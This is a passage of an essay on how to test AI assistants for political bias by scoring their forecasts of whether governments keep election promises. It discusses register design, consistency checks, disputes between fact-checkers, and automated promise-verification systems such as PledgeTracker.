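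That calculation assumes that the promises succeed or fail independently, but promises by the same government don't. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1 and the test includes 100 promises from each government, it would need about 43 governments per party. With a correlation of 0.01, it would need eight. No assistant will stay in use through eight national governments of the same party.

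Organisers could avoid this problem by checking assessments of promises made at lower levels of government. A large party may run dozens of states, cities or councils at once, so organisers could compare many governments from both parties in the same years. A national recession would affect both parties' promises, so much of its effect would cancel out. The results might not apply to national manifestos, but they would show whether an assistant tends to overrate one party's promises.

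Even a clear gap wouldn't prove political bias. If a pandemic began just after one party took office, any reasonable forecaster would have been too optimistic about that party's promises. The party-swap test avoids this problem, and testers can run it as often as they like without waiting for outcomes. But it can only show that a party's name changes the estimate, while signed errors can show which estimate was closer to the truth. A lean that appears in both tests would therefore be much stronger evidence of bias than a lean in only one.

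### What outcomes can't settle

The register would void every forecast about a losing candidate's promises, and Full Fact doesn't track the opposition's pledges either. An assistant could therefore be very unfair to a party that never wins, and nobody could detect this from the register.

A partial remedy is to also ask, for each pledge, whether the policy will happen even if the party loses. The answer would show whether the assistant understood the policy's prospects, though it wouldn't show what the losing party would have done. Evidence from a city or region the party governs would be a better guide to that. Bosse and colleagues leave questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" to future work, though they expect them to be especially useful for decisions.

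A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Suppose newspapers report that an assistant gives the insulation law a 10% chance because councils have no inspectors, and the embarrassed government pays for some. If landlords then finish on time, the assistant scores badly even though its warning helped. A low forecast could also discourage landlords from complying with a law they expect to fail. The organisers could keep a random half of the register sealed and publish only a digital fingerprint of that half, which would later prove that nobody had altered it. If promises with published forecasts succeeded at a different rate from those with sealed forecasts, the publicity probably affected the outcomes. Sealing wouldn't remove the influence of private conversations, since the assistant would still answer any voter who asked.

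Effects are also difficult to check because somebody has to study them. The entry above needs a study that uses owner-occupied homes to estimate what would have happened without the law. If nobody carries one out, the forecast is void, so effects will be scored only for policies that someone chose to evaluate, and these may be unusually well run. Organisers could make studies more likely by favouring policies that start in some places before others, which gives researchers a natural comparison.

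Developers will probably have withdrawn the model before the results are in. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political bias in November 2025, and by October 2026 it was testing Sonnet 5.5. A 2030 score for a 2026 model is of little direct use to voters in 2030, but it can still show whether a method worked, such as starting from two reference classes and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. The organisers could also ask each new model about promises that are still open, and score all the models on the same outcomes. They would have to compare forecasts made on the same date, because a model that answers two years later has much more evidence. They could keep copies of models whose weights anyone can download.

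### Faster checks

Interim milestones give earlier results, although a government that misses one by a month may still keep the promise. For the insulation law, the register could include questions on whether the government will introduce the bill within six months, define the standard within 18, and fund inspectors in its second budget. Deadlines this short tend to favour pessimists. Bosse and colleagues noticed that for questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always no. An assistant could score well by always expecting delay, so it should have to beat a benchmark that does the same.

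Logical consistency checks need no outcomes at all. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that any set of probabilities should obey. Four of them apply easily to promises:

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | If the law has a 90% chance of passing, it has a 10% chance of not passing |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | "Will the bill become law?" should also get 90% |
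| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than something it guarantees | Insulating 95% of homes can't be more likely than insulating 60% |
| And/or | The chances of two events add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one | If the law has 90%, an inspection budget has 40% and both together have 38%, at least one must have 92% |

A voter who asks the assistant the same question in two ways and gets 90% and 60% has found a mistake without waiting four years. The four checks can expose a bad forecaster this way, but passing them doesn't show that an assistant forecasts well, because one that answered 50% to everything would also pass.

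### Who decides whether a promise was kept?

Before the April 2026 election in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, people disagreed about whether the governing party, the DMK, had kept most of its 505 promises from 2021. South First's *DMK delivers 394 of 505 poll promises; women-centric schemes lag* (2026) puts the number kept at 394, or 78%. IANS's *'Only 13 pc of promises delivered'* reports that Anbumani Ramadoss, the leader of a rival party, counted 66, or 13%. His report came out in August 2025, about seven months before South First's article, but that can't explain most of the difference. An assistant that had given the promises an average chance of 50% of being kept would have been 28 points too pessimistic by South First's count and 37 points too optimistic by Ramadoss's.

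Official statistics settle many disputes if the entry specifies the exact data series. The DMK promised five million jobs in five years. South First reports that the chief minister claimed more than six million, citing data from the national provident fund, a retirement scheme for employees. People who join the fund haven't necessarily found new jobs, so a register entry would have needed to specify beforehand whether they counted. Governments also control many official statistics and can redefine or discontinue them, which is another reason to name a second source.

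If a promise needs interpretation, a panel with members from several parties could decide whether it was kept. The members should agree on the criteria before the election and judge the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. They will probably be tempted to vote for their own side, so a verdict should require support from more than one party, and the organisers should publish the cases on which the panel split. Full Fact already uses a simpler form of collective judgement, in which a fact-checker discusses each verdict with at least two other senior colleagues.

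The organisers could instead rely on professional fact-checkers, but researchers disagree about how reliable they are. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for treating a statement containing several facts as one fact, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happened. They argued that fact-checkers who do this assume political facts are never ambiguous, so any politician who disagrees must be lying.

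Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that critics of fact-checking had generalised from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and reported that fact-checkers agreed with one another to a high degree. According to the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, the leading fact-checkers agreed 95% to 100% of the time on claims in political advertisements from 2008 and 2012. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that agreement doesn't show accuracy, since fact-checkers might share the same political biases.

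Later studies suggest that fact-checkers agree more when a statement is clearly true or clearly false. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between. Both had checked only one statement in ten. Measured agreement also depends on how researchers match the two rating scales. Poynter (2017) quotes editors from both organisations who objected that one such comparison had matched their ratings too rigidly.

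*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) found only one real conflict among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report in *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* that 228 of the 749 verdicts conflicted before the researchers examined them by hand. Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other on the substance, but their labels often differ, which matters because a register has to turn labels into ones and zeros.

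Uscinski is right that judges can agree and still be wrong. His objection is strongest for a policy's effects, because judges have to decide what caused them. It is weaker for enactment, because anyone can look up whether parliament passed a law. A register also avoids two of the practices that he and Butler criticised, since it splits a promise into separate questions and nobody rates a forecast until the deadline has passed. So the organisers could reasonably use fact-checkers for enactment and most questions of delivery, and leave effects to published evaluations.

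### Can software do the judging?

Research on automated "promise verification" has mostly studied companies. Chen, Seki and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 6*, describe a competition called PromiseEval, which used corporate reports on environmental, social and governance matters in five languages. Systems had to say whether a passage contained a promise, whether it gave evidence of action, how clearly the evidence supported the promise, and when someone should check it. None of the tasks asked whether the company later kept its word. These were the best overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

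| Language | Best team | Baseline system |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| French | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| Chinese | 0.561 | 0.360 |
| Korean | 0.549 | 0.636 |
| Japanese | 0.531 | 0.606 |

Most teams therefore scored only slightly above the baseline, or below it. The leading English system scored 0.760 for spotting promises but only 0.526 for working out when to check them, which is the task most relevant to a register. The data also contain few examples of deception. Only ten of the 1,000 English passages are labelled "misleading". *ESGPT* (2026), a language model for this kind of corporate report, reuses PromiseEval's English, French and Japanese data, so it doesn't extend the work to politicians.

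Full Fact's staff tried *PledgeTracker* on 68 Labour pledges between June and September 2025. The system searched for recent news about each pledge and built a timeline of events. Two fact-checkers then marked which events helped to show whether the government was keeping its promise. About 76% of the events the system selected were useful, and it selected about 55% of the useful ones. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.64.

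In a smaller comparison, *PledgeTracker* scored 0.78 for finding useful web pages, compared with 0.23 for Google Search and 0.03 for GPT-4o with web search. Of the 61 pages GPT-4o returned, only one fell within the right dates. These figures probably make *PledgeTracker* look better than it is, because the comparison covered only 13 requests, all of which had produced at least one useful event, and counted only pages that one of the three tools had found. Still, *PledgeTracker*, which leaves the verdict to people, alerted Full Fact to a little-noticed High Court ruling on taxing private school fees.

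The Greek system in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* does give verdicts, but it was tested on only nine promises from three laws. It labelled two as fulfilled, five as deferred and two as contradicted, and no legal expert has yet checked these verdicts.

Bosse and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can settle forecasting questions. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 cases and found four mistakes. The system gave two wrong answers and answered two questions that it should have declared void. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions. The system also struggled to confirm that obscure events had not happened, since finding no news about them proves little. Broken promises are often hard to confirm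 for the same reason, because a council that never hires the inspectors it promised doesn't announce it.

Better sources may help. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used PolitiFact's archive of more than 24,000 checked claims. It found that models were unreliable even with reasoning and web search, but performed well when given a curated database of fact-checks. The models tested are now old, and a fact-check largely contains the answer. There may also be no fact-check yet for a promise that has only just reached its deadline.

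People could settle most of a register. Bosse and colleagues' expert, who had AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, 300 pledges with three questions each would take 195 hours, or about five weeks full-time for one person. Some promises would take far longer, especially where the judges had to compare local budgets, but this is a small job for a test that lasts four or five years. Software could monitor the news and collect the documents, while people made the final decisions. If an AI system settled some questions, it should come from a different developer than the assistant under test, and people should check a random sample of its verdicts for each party, because errors that favoured one party would otherwise look like bias in the assistant's forecasts.
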